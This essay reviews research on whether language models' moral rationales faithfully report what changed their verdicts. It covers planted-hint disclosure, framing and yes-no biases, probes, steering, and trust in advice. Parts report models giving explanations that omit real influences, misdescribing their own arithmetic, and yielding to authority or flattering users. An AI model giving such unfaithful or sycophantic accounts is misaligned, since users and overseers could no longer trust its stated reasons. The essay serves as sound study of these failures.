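An invented example shows how much such a test can establish. A researcher gives a chatbot 200 short dilemmas, each about a person with a stated occupation, and asks for a verdict and a rationale. She then changes the occupation, for example from accountant to cleaner, and asks again. The verdict flips in 40 cases, and in 6 of these the rationale for the new verdict mentions the occupation. She also repeats the original 200 questions unchanged, and 10 verdicts flip.

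| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip after the swap | 40 ÷ 200 | 20% |
| Verdicts that flip on a simple rerun | 10 ÷ 200 | 5% |
| Flips due to the occupation | 40 − 10 | about 30 |
| Disclosure rate for all flips | 6 ÷ 40 | 15% |
| Disclosure rate for flips due to the occupation | from 0 ÷ 30 to 6 ÷ 30 | 0% to 20% |

She can conclude that occupation affected the verdicts, but the figure of 30 is only an estimate, with a rough 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 43. She also does not know which 30 of the 40 flips were due to the occupation. The disclosure rate among those 30 is 0% if all six mentions came with flips that would have happened anyway, and 20% if none did. Either way, at least 24 of about 30 rationales failed to mention an influence that had changed the verdict.

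She can't conclude that any particular rationale was unfaithful, because the flip may have been random. To find out, she would have to ask both versions of the dilemma many times, as Matton and colleagues did. Repeated runs would also reveal effects that a single comparison misses. Suppose the chatbot calls an act wrong in 30 of 50 runs when an accountant does it, and in 45 of 50 when a cleaner does. Its usual verdict is "wrong" for both versions, so the dilemma would probably be among the 160 that didn't flip, even though the occupation made a considerable difference.

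The six mentions need checking too. "The cleaner lied to his employer" includes the occupation but doesn't indicate that it affected the judgement. A rationale can also convey that influence without naming the occupation, for example by stating that the man "was trusted with the company's money". A keyword count would wrongly include the first and miss the second.

The test also doesn't show that the influence was bad. An accountant who falsifies a claim may be breaking a professional duty that a cleaner doesn't have, in which case his occupation would help justify the judgement as well as explain it. The rationale should still have mentioned his occupation, so that the reader could judge whether it deserved that weight.

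As a further control, the researcher could change a detail that should not matter, such as the street name, because any edit might flip a few verdicts. If that change flipped 25 verdicts, she could attribute only about 15 of the earlier flips to the occupation.

### Predicting the answer to a changed case

If a rationale reports what moved the model, it should help a reader predict what the model will do when the case changes. Researchers call this property simulatability. To test it, they can show people a question with the model's verdict and rationale, change the case, and ask what the model will answer now. The simplest useful score compares these people with others who did not see the rationale:

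simulatability gain = share of correct predictions with the rationale − share without it

In the expense case, the chatbot's rationale was that the colleague could have asked openly for a salary advance. A reader might infer that the chatbot would be more lenient if the employer never gave advances. If the researcher adds that fact and the verdict does not change, the rationale has misled the reader.

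Subtracting readers' accuracy without the rationale from their accuracy with it is important for moral questions because readers can often guess a sensible verdict from their own sense of right and wrong. If they predict 85% of verdicts correctly without the rationale and 87% with it, the rationale has added only two percentage points.

The result also depends on which changes the researcher tries. If she changes only the facts of the case, a rationale that leaves out the influence of the employee's phrasing could get a perfect score. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a rationale can omit a planted hint and still let an observer reproduce the model's answer. A low score is also ambiguous, because a rationale can name all the right considerations without indicating how much each one counted. The reader then can't predict the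 model's answer when two of them conflict.

### Does leaving something out make a rationale unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation without further checks. They count it as faithful only if it includes every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer, though it doesn't have to include every computation. They also list soundness, meaning correct reasoning, among their conditions, but concede that it isn't strictly required. Soundness fits badly with the other conditions, because a chain of thought can accurately describe a bad argument that the model used.

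A chain of thought may be unfaithful partly because a language model carries out many computations in parallel, while the chain of thought has to present a single line of reasoning. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

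They also argue that researchers rely on chains of thought too readily. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and 21.7% contained a method or safety argument that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

Zaman and Srivastava, responding to an earlier version of this argument, say that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They gave planted hints to three small models, and by the usual standard at least 80% of the resulting chains of thought were unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other tests to the same chains. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so these answers had depended on the reasoning. In the second, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked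 whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

They also checked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. Suppose it switches to the hinted answer in *n* samples and mentions the hint in *c* of them. The chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen samples mentions the hint is:

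faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*, and the researchers average the result over all questions. With the professor hint, one model came close to 0.9 at 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With hints in the metadata or in visual markings, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint was incompleteness.

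That reading is generous, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its answers would also score about 0.9 in 16 attempts. The employee reads one answer, and she can infer little from the score about whether that answer mentions the hint.

They also found, and this is harder to dismiss, that the hint influenced the answer partly by changing the chain of thought, even when the chain of thought did not mention the hint. Such a chain of thought helps determine the answer rather than merely accompanying a decision the model had already made, but a reader still can't learn about the hint from it.

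The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that planted hints may overstate the problem. Both accept that models often leave out something that changed the answer, and they disagree mainly about what to call the omission. The name matters less to the employee than what was left out. She doesn't need a full account of the model's arithmetic, but she would want to know that the phrasing of her question had decided the verdict.

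### When the model needs its reasoning

Barez and colleagues summarise a different reason some researchers give for trusting chains of thought. If a model can't solve a task without writing out intermediate steps, the text is part of the computation, so the answer has to depend on it. A model that plans something harmful and complicated may then have to write the plan down where a monitor can read it. Some sign of the plan in the text is enough for this, even if the text isn't a complete account of the model's reasoning.

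Barez and colleagues accept that this may be true of some tasks and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. The results of Lanham and colleagues fit that view, since their model relied on its reasoning far more in algebra than in easy science. But a model's performance can depend on the presence of reasoning text even when the meaning of that text is irrelevant. Lanham and colleagues found that meaningless filler didn't help, but some later researchers found that it did help models solve problems, particularly after suitable training. Others found that models trained on random or corrupted reasoning could do about as well as those trained on correct reasoning.

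A short moral verdict is usually on the easy side of this divide. The chatbot can answer "should I report him?" with a single word and doesn't have to work through intermediate steps first. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, models usually favoured honesty even without deliberating. The argument from difficulty therefore gives little reason to trust a rationale for such a verdict, and none if the rationale comes after the verdict.

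However, a model that can answer without reasoning may still answer differently when it reasons first, as the models tested by Samway and colleagues did. A moral question can also be hard enough that a model needs to write out its reasoning. For example, if a hospital has to divide four ventilators among nine patients under several conflicting rules, a model may have to list who qualifies under each rule before it can reach a defensible answer.

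Researchers can check which kind of case they have by asking the model for its verdict many times with the reasoning and many times with dots in its place. If the verdicts differ between the two sets, the reasoning probably made a difference. But this would not show why the model wrote that reasoning. Even in a hard case, a leading question could determine which considerations the model mentions.

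## What the tests show about moral rationales

Researchers have collected four kinds of evidence about moral rationales. They have compared models' reasons with people's, checked whether a model's reasons fit its choices, changed details of a case to see whether the verdict changes, and examined the models' internal workings. The first two kinds concern only the text, so they can show what a rationale contains but not whether it is faithful. The other two can test faithfulness only if researchers also compare the results with the rationale, which few of the studies below do.

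### Same verdict, different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge the same 500 short cases and give reasons. They drew the cases from ETHICS, an existing set of moral questions, taking 100 on each of five subjects: everyday wrongdoing, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people judged each case, out of a pool of five with a broadly Central European background.

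Three commercial frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority human verdict 88.3% to 88.9% of the time, and four smaller open models matched it 78.5% to 85.9% of the time. Any two people agreed 88.1% of the time, but this figure is not directly comparable because matching a majority is easier than matching one other person.

In the everyday cases, people and models who judged an act wrong also picked one or more principles from a list of ten: avoiding harm, truthfulness, keeping promises, justice, making amends, doing good, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. The researchers compared each pair of selections using the Jaccard overlap:

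overlap = principles that both picked ÷ principles that at least one picked

Suppose a friend of the employee cites truthfulness and promise-keeping to explain why the false expense claim was wrong, and a chatbot cites truthfulness and harm. Between them they name three principles and share one, so their overlap is 0.33.

| What they picked | Two people | Two frontier models | Two open models | A person and a model |
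|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| What was wrong or right with the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Reason in justice cases | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

The last two rows allowed only one choice, so these figures show how often two judges picked the same option.

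The overlap between people and models was 0.350, compared with 0.420 between two people, so a model shared five-sixths as much with a person as another person did. The gap was smaller still for the principles in the excuse cases. The last column pools the frontier models with the open ones, so it doesn't show how close the frontier models came on their own. With only five annotators and no margins of error for the overlaps, the difference between 0.350 and 0.420 is weak evidence that models have different moral reasons from people.

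The frontier models agreed with one another far more than people did. If the employee asks a second frontier model about her colleague, it will probably cite mostly the same principles as the first, whereas a second friend might think of something new. So agreement between two chatbots is poor evidence that they have covered all the considerations.

There is better evidence that people and models preferred different kinds of reason. When assessing excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" to the duty (37.9%), while frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). People can't have chosen "morally wrong" more than 37.9% of the time, because it wasn't their most common choice, so the models chose it at least 19 points more often. Ordinary disagreement among people would not explain such a large shift in one direction, although the five annotators might share an unusual way of using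 the categories.

In one case, someone says he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three people and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, presumably because a thief owes the toll like anyone else, but every model called it morally wrong. Several models also chose "morally wrong" when someone said that a dog didn't need a walk soon because it had gone for one the day before. In the everyday cases, harm was the most common principle for both people and models. Frontier models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% of selections against 18.4%) and cited promises and truthfulness less often.

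These differences could matter to a reader who wants to know exactly what was wrong with an act. But we can't tell from them which rationales are faithful, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. A model that chose "morally wrong" at the toll booth may have accurately reported that the theft determined its verdict.

### Do the reasons fit the choice?

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* examines whether models' reasons match their choices, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas and sorted their reasons into six stages, which he thought people pass through in order as they mature. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that could save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it.

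The researchers put this and five other classic dilemmas to 13 models. They asked the question plainly, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to answer as a moral philosopher. An AI judge then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

| Stage | What the reasons appeal to | Model responses | Human adults (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
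| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | What other people expect | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Rules and social order | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Rights and principles that a society could agree on | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | 5% |

The top two stages account for 86% of the models' responses but only about 20% of adults'. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. The researchers attribute this to preference training and call it "moral ventriloquism".

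Their most direct evidence is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave reasons from stages 5 and 6 for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. Across all the models, however, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

This gap is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. Someone might say Heinz should steal the drug because a life matters more than property (a high stage) or because his wife's family would expect it (a lower one), so the choice to steal doesn't belong to either stage. The study describes how the judge assigned a stage to a response, but not how the researchers assigned one to a choice. If they based it on the reasons in the response, the two scores are not independent. If they decided in advance which choices were mature, a gap may show only that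 a model disagreed with them about the dilemma.

A simpler test is whether someone who reads only a model's reasons can tell which option it chose. Yuan and colleagues tested deliberations about honesty in roughly this way, without a theory of moral development.

The comparison with human development has problems too. A child may have to grow up before she can reason about universal principles, but a language model learns from text written by people at every stage, including philosophers. We have no obvious reason to expect it to pass through the stages in order or to end up where most adults do. The researchers acknowledge that the highest stages closely resemble what preference training rewards, so models might score highly simply because the test and the training favour the same language. They also cite the Moral Machine for their human baseline, but it recorded whom people would save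 and did not classify their reasons by stage.

The researchers also interpret the models' similar stages across the six dilemmas as "near-robotic" rigidity. But a person who always reasoned from principles would also score at similar stages. She could appeal to the value of life in the Heinz dilemma and to the patient's right to know in a dilemma about a doctor tempted to lie, and a judge could place both answers in stage 5.

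Some of the study's numbers also conflict. The researchers scored how much the distribution of the models' stages differed from that of adults, with 0 meaning no difference. According to one figure caption, the models' scores range from 0.20 to 0.76, but according to another, every model scored above 0.60. Both can be right only if the captions use different versions of the measure. The percentages in the table above imply an average stage of 5.12, but the averages for the three kinds of prompt are all higher (5.20, 5.48 and 5.61). According to an appendix, all responses from the 13 models are in stages 5 and 6, but 14% of the responses in the table are below stage 5.

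All these figures still suggest that models usually appeal to rights and principles, so the description of their language is probably right. The figures don't establish how far the models differ from people, and the study provides only weak evidence that the models' reasons fail to match their choices.

### Wording that changes the verdict

The influence of the employee's phrasing has so far been hypothetical, but *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a similar effect in actual models. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the meeting to help and when asked whether to stay in the meeting rather than help, which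 would mean neither leaving nor staying.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies behind this finding. In the first, 285 people in the US and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide. The models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did. The second study, with 474 new participants, compared logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models' answers again depended on the wording, while people's remained fairly stable. The third study found the same biases in everyday conflicts from Reddit. However, Cheung and colleagues reported in a preprint that GPT-4o did not share the other models' tendency to say "no".

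The fourth study found both biases in the version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had trained as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training or in one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training caused the biases, at least in Llama. Raters who see one answer at a time cannot notice that the model would have contradicted itself if the question had been worded differently.

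A model's preference for doing nothing is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used 218 pairs of questions to try to measure the preference for doing nothing. In one pair, your friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first question, he is waiting for your instruction and you can tell him to proceed. In the second, he is about to do it and you can stop him. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first case and lets it die in the second.

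Eight small or older models answered "no" to both questions in 6.3% to 55.0% of the pairs. The average was 30%, but the researchers had selected cases likely to reveal this pattern. On a random sample from the full set, the average was about 17%. In these questions, "no" always means doing nothing, so a habit of saying "no" would give the same result as a preference for inaction. Instructions to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, though some of the change came from models choosing to act in both cases, which is just as inconsistent.

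In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated several of these influences in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang asked some questions about whether the model approved of an action and others about whether it opposed the action. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and in other trials replaced these words with neutral labels such as A and B. The bias measures run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

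Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall bias, at −0.91. Most of this (−0.70) came from favouring the word "no", and the rest (−0.21) from favouring whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no questions, at −0.08. But when the answers had neutral labels, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42).

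That is close to the tendency imagined in the employee's case, but Luna barely showed it when the available answers were "yes" and "no". Other models had the opposite tendency, so the employee could not correct for the effect without knowing which model she was using and how the developer had configured it. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but every configuration had at least one detectable bias.

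Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had another model record which option they had chosen. These decisions closely matched the models' ratings of the options on a numerical scale (median correlation 0.87). This is encouraging for ordinary chatbot users, who rarely demand a one-word answer. But the models saw both options side by side, so the test doesn't show what happens when the employee mentions only one.

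Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that findings about models' moral preferences from earlier studies, which had not controlled for this, could not be upheld.

### The people in the case and the person asking

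Other researchers have changed who is involved in the dilemma. Xu, Zhu and Yan varied protected attributes, alone and in combination, in four dilemmas. In 50,400 trials across nine models, they found significant biases in every model. The direction of the bias depended on the model and the dilemma, and open models showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* estimates how much gender, age, fitness and social status each affect which people a model would save from a self-driving car.

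A model's stated rationale could easily hide the influence of gender on its choice. Samway and colleagues classified models' reasons using 16 rationales, none of which is a preference for one gender. If a model chose to save a woman because she was a woman but wrote that she was more vulnerable, their method would record the reason as concern for the vulnerable.

Researchers have less evidence about whether models change a moral verdict to suit the user. The closest test is in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), where Huang, Kwak and An challenged each of 40 moral judgements by Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B in three ways. The models said they had changed their judgement in 39 of 40 cases after an appeal to authority, in 31 after emotional pressure, and in 24 after an argument about consequences.

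These numbers include judgements that the models only modified. The study also had no neutral follow-up such as "are you sure?", which might also have changed some answers. A new argument about consequences can be a good reason to reconsider, so not every change was a failure. An authority's opinion may also be relevant evidence, but the models changed their judgements in response to it almost every time, which is worrying. The study still doesn't test the employee's situation, because she only revealed which option she had in mind and didn't argue with the chatbot.

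### Which studies checked the rationale?

The results on wording, identity and pressure show that these features can change a model's verdict, but they don't show how often its rationale mentions them. The study by Matton and colleagues, which includes the example of the two nurses, is still the clearest comparison of what changes a verdict with what the rationale mentions, but its questions were about social bias and medicine, not the usual moral dilemmas.

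We can still infer something about the missing rationales from contradictory answers. Suppose a chatbot answers "no" when asked whether you should leave the meeting, because you have a duty to your colleagues, and "no" when asked whether you should stay, because your roommate needs you. If it answers this way consistently when researchers repeat the questions, the wording must have changed the verdict, since nothing else differed. Both rationales omit this influence, however sensible they sound.

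We don't know how common such rationales are. Rationales might sometimes mention that a question is leading, particularly if the model generates reasoning before it answers. Researchers who already have pairs of equivalent moral questions could find out by also collecting rationales and calculating a disclosure rate, as in studies of planted hints.

### Certainty about who gets the kidney

A rationale can also leave out how close a decision was. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with participants in earlier studies of kidney allocation. In each question, the models had to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol intake and number of dependent family members. The researchers put the same 14 questions to each model 60 times.

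People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. Models departed from their own usual choice much less often, from 0.24% of answers for Llama-3.3-70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models agreed with most people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. But when only the number of dependants differed, Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred the patient with fewer.

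The difference in variability doesn't show that the models were more decided than individual people. The human figure comes from many people, who may each have had a firm view but disagreed with one another. One model answering 60 times is more like one person answering the same question 60 times, who might be just as consistent.

Offering a coin flip is a better test of indecision because it lets a person or model decline to choose. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State University report on the study (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini says that people often express indecision but models "almost never" do, even when offered a coin flip. Dickerson and colleagues got models to express more indecision by training them further on a small number of human decisions, but the models still did not match people's uncertainty well.

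The study doesn't rule out that the models strongly preferred one patient. If they did, a confident rationale would have been faithful, but it could still be a poor guide to the moral question if it didn't indicate that reasonable people disagree. The researchers asked for a choice in a fixed format and compared only these choices, so they did not test whether a rationale would have mentioned the case for the other patient.

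The employee could check for one kind of hidden uncertainty by asking the same question in several new conversations. If the chatbot sometimes says "yes" and sometimes "no" but sounds sure each time, its rationales leave out how unsettled its verdict is. Even if it says "yes" ten times out of ten, the question may still be hard, because consistent answers show only that the verdict is stable.

### What a probe can and cannot show

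Researchers often use a probe to look for moral reasoning inside a model. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, like the one Esakkiraja and colleagues trained. Huang, Kwak and An, whose persuasion test appears above, used probes to look for five moral theories: Kant's ethics of duty, utilitarianism (which compares overall benefits and harms), virtue ethics, and two theories that base morality on what people could agree to.

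Researchers had three models reason through 1,200 moral questions in four steps. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five moral theories at each step, according to how much the text relied on each theory. The researchers call this sequence of scores a moral reasoning trajectory. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of trajectories kept the same leading theory throughout.

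These switches aren't necessarily a sign of confusion, because the leading theory often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in emphasis could count as a switch. The instructions for the third step also encouraged switching by asking the models to consider several perspectives. In a separate experiment, models that reasoned in these steps matched the datasets' labels in 60.8% of cases when they could combine theories and 53.4% when they had to use one. A person may likewise reach a better judgement by considering both the child's need and the duty not to deceive than by considering only one of them.

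Readers may not notice these switches. Three people rated the trajectories for coherence on a scale from 0 to 100, and those that switched theories averaged about 81, the same as those that kept to one. Huang and colleagues caution that a single rating may have been too crude to detect the difference.

For Llama and Qwen, whose activations were available, the researchers trained a separate probe on each layer of the network. The probe takes the activations *h* at the end of a step and predicts how the points are divided:

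predicted shares = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*, and the softmax function turns the result into five shares that add up to 1. The researchers measured the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Llama's best probe had an error of 0.123, compared with 0.159 for a prediction that used only the step number. Qwen's figures were 0.137 and 0.165. The probes therefore found some information about the theories, though the improvement was moderate. In Llama, 26 of the 81 layers did nearly as well as the best one, so the information was present in more than one layer.

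A probe cannot show that the model used this information to reach its verdict. The activations came from the end of each step, after the model had written the text that GPT-OSS-120B scored. If a chatbot has just written about a duty not to deceive, its activations will contain information about duty even if the phrasing of the question had already determined its answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using activations from before the deliberation, and also changed them to test for a causal effect.

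### Changing or removing part of the model

Huang and colleagues made a similar intervention, which researchers call steering. They calculated the average difference *v* between activations from trajectories that kept to one theory and from those that switched. They then added a multiple of this difference while the model was writing:

new activations = *h* + α*v*

Here α sets the strength of the change. If steering towards consistency had reliably improved the models' judgements, this would have been evidence that consistency matters to the verdict. Before steering, consistent trajectories were slightly more accurate than switching ones in both models. Steering increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but in Llama it turned a 1.3-point advantage into a 0.2-point disadvantage.

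The experiment produced opposite results in two models, so it provides little evidence about how moral reasoning affects verdicts in general. The researchers also compressed the steered models but not the models used for comparison, so compression could account for part of the change.

Probes read the theories best at different layers from those where steering seemed most promising. The best probes were at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen. A rougher calculation, which changed stored activations without generating new text, gave the largest reductions in switching at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen. This calculation gives only an upper limit on the effect and cannot identify the best layer for steering. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a model uses information wherever a probe can find it.

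Researchers can also use ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites a study by Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), who used ablation to identify groups of neurons specialised for different "moral foundations", broad kinds of moral concern such as care, fairness and loyalty. If switching off a group changes the model's moral answers, the group must have contributed to them somehow, which a probe cannot establish. But the same neurons may also help with grammar or general knowledge, so researchers need to check that the model can still answer questions unrelated to morality. If the moral answers don't change, another part of the network may have taken over.

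None of these internal experiments tested whether a moral rationale was faithful. In the expense case, researchers could look for the part of the model's activations that represents the child's illness and remove it while the model reaches its verdict. If "yes" became more likely, the illness had been counting against reporting the colleague, and the rationale should include that. They could then do the same for the phrasing of the employee's question. To interpret the results, they would need to be sure they had removed only the intended information, which is harder to confirm than when deleting a sentence from the question.

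## Whether trust in a moral judgement needs a faithful explanation

Suppose researchers found that the phrasing of the employee's question had decided the chatbot's verdict, so its rationale about deception and salary advances was unfaithful. She might object that the rationale was still right about her colleague. Whether she could trust the verdict would depend on what trust in a moral judgement requires. Some writers think she needs to know what actually produced the verdict. Others would accept either a sound argument, whatever its origin, or evidence that the system is usually right. Still others think she should not take a moral verdict on trust at all, because she ought to understand for herself why it is correct.

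### Knowing what moved the model

If the chatbot said "yes" because of the deception, the employee can expect it to be more lenient towards a colleague who claimed too much by mistake. If it said "yes" because she asked "should I report him?", its verdict on the honest mistake will also depend on how she words the question. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* similarly distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). It argues that we need to assess competence in order to predict what a model will do next and decide how far the public should trust it.

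Faithful explanations can also reveal bias. A model that judges cleaners more harshly than accountants may still be right about a particular cleaner, so nobody could detect the bias from that verdict alone. If the explanation stated that the cleaner's occupation influenced the verdict, the reader could object to that influence.

The employee may also want to know whose values the chatbot applied. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and need not have a stable one of their own. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, explains why this matters when people defer to an adviser. Someone might ask a priest whether to lie to her parents about how well they raised her. If the priest weighs her own values of honesty and respect for parents, he acts as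 a kind of moral calculator. Howell finds this less troubling than adopting a new value on the priest's word, but more troubling if she doesn't know which values he used. An unfaithful rationale could lead the employee to think that the chatbot had applied her values when it had applied someone else's.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, deny that trust requires knowing how something works. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although scientists still don't fully understand how the drug works. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

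The sports car example supports the case for faithfulness more than it weakens it. Calibrating trust sometimes means lowering it, and here people would be right to distrust the algorithm but would know to do so only because they had an accurate explanation. The paracetamol example is harder to answer, but it depends on trials in which patients could report whether their pain had gone, and moral advice has no equally simple test.

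Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that those who build and use algorithms for morally significant decisions about people, such as parole or loans, have a duty to make those algorithms explicable, but that other considerations can override this duty. In medical diagnosis, for example, a more accurate system may be preferable even if nobody can explain its outputs. That trade-off is difficult to defend for contested moral questions, because nobody can show that the unexplained system is more accurate.

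According to Cheon, explanations help the person making a decision to act autonomously and give the person affected by it grounds for trust. In the expense case, these are different people. The employee might be satisfied with a good argument for reporting her colleague. But the colleague could lose his job, and he would have reason to complain if he learned that the advice to report him had depended on the wording of a question he never saw.

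### A good argument from any source

Babic and colleagues base their own position on the difference between explaining reasons, which they call "motivating", and justifying reasons, which they call "normative". In one of their examples, John fears he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have been tested at his doctor's without putting anyone at risk. They argue that only justifying reasons matter when morally assessing an AI's decision. They add that common post-hoc explanation methods are meant to provide explaining reasons but usually fail to do so.

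They compare the reader of a justification to an appeal judge. In many US appeals, the judge accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. If the written reasons are sound, she upholds the decision without investigating whether, for example, a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is too inclined to believe the police.

Whether an argument is good doesn't depend on why someone gave it. A valid mathematical proof doesn't become invalid because a student copied it, and the point about the salary advance doesn't become false because a chatbot made it for a bad reason. But a reader who has checked an argument completely no longer has to trust its source. Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief. If advice leads someone to see the reasons for herself, the advice may have prompted her belief, but the reasons now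 sustain it. So the employee needs to trust the chatbot only for what she can't check.

In a footnote, Babic and colleagues allow one exception to their analogy. Evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would matter, however good the written reasons were. This exception is more important than its place in a footnote suggests. A bribed judge might have written an equally good judgment for the other side if they had paid instead, so the quality of the reasons is no longer much evidence of who should have won. The same problem arises when a chatbot's answer depends on how a question is phrased and the chatbot then writes a good defence of that answer.

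The appeal judge also has much more to work with than the employee, who has only three sentences. The judge can read the trial record, lawyers for each side have told her what the other left out, and she and the trial judge share a legal standard.

Babic and colleagues think a model must be reliable as well as justifiable, and that people should supply the justification, because machines are poor at choosing between competing values. They are therefore not defending the rationales that chatbots write. They also want people to examine the pattern of decisions. In their example, 50 young, healthy Black patients and 50 older, sicker white patients are waiting for kidneys, and an algorithm gives the white patients the first 50 places in the queue. Tom, a Black patient, is in 57th place. If he were given the rationale that sicker patients go first, he might find it reasonable until he saw the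 whole queue.

### What the rationale leaves out

The chatbot could have replaced its three sentences in favour of reporting with these: "Your colleague may lose his job, and his child would then go without medicine. You can't control how your employer reacts. You could first ask him to repay the money himself." She could check every sentence in either version and find no mistake.

To know how much weight to give the version she received, she would need to know how the chatbot arrived at it. If it weighed the considerations on both sides and found the case for reporting stronger, its rationale is evidence that reporting is right. But if it took its "yes" from her phrasing and then looked for support, the rationale shows only that a case for reporting exists, and in most moral dilemmas a decent case exists for either option.

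Language models can often argue either side of a moral question, as ChatGPT did on the trolley problem. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper on AI advice, cites later tests with the ELEPHANT benchmark, in which models tended to affirm both sides of moral conflicts and to protect the user's self-image. If two people separately ask such a model about their quarrel, each may get a convincing argument that they were in the right.

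The employee can probably think of the missing considerations herself when they are obvious, such as the risk to her colleague's job. But people often ask for advice because they suspect they have missed something, and then they are least able to notice what the adviser has left out.

### What a convincing rationale is worth

An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the employee thinks, before she reads any rationale, that the chatbot's verdicts on questions like hers are sound 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a verdict is sound once she has read a convincing rationale for it is:

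P(sound | convincing) = 0.70 × *a* ÷ (0.70 × *a* + 0.30 × *b*)

Here *a* is the share of sound verdicts for which the chatbot produces a convincing rationale, and *b* is the corresponding share of unsound verdicts. The table compares two imaginary chatbots. The first can defend almost any verdict, but the second has trouble defending unsound ones.

| Illustrative figures | Defends almost anything | Has trouble defending unsound verdicts |
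|---|---|---|
| Sound verdicts with a convincing rationale (*a*) | 95% | 90% |
| Unsound verdicts with a convincing rationale (*b*) | 90% | 30% |
| Probability of soundness before reading | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After a convincing rationale | 0.71 | 0.875 |
| After an unconvincing rationale | 0.54 | 0.25 |

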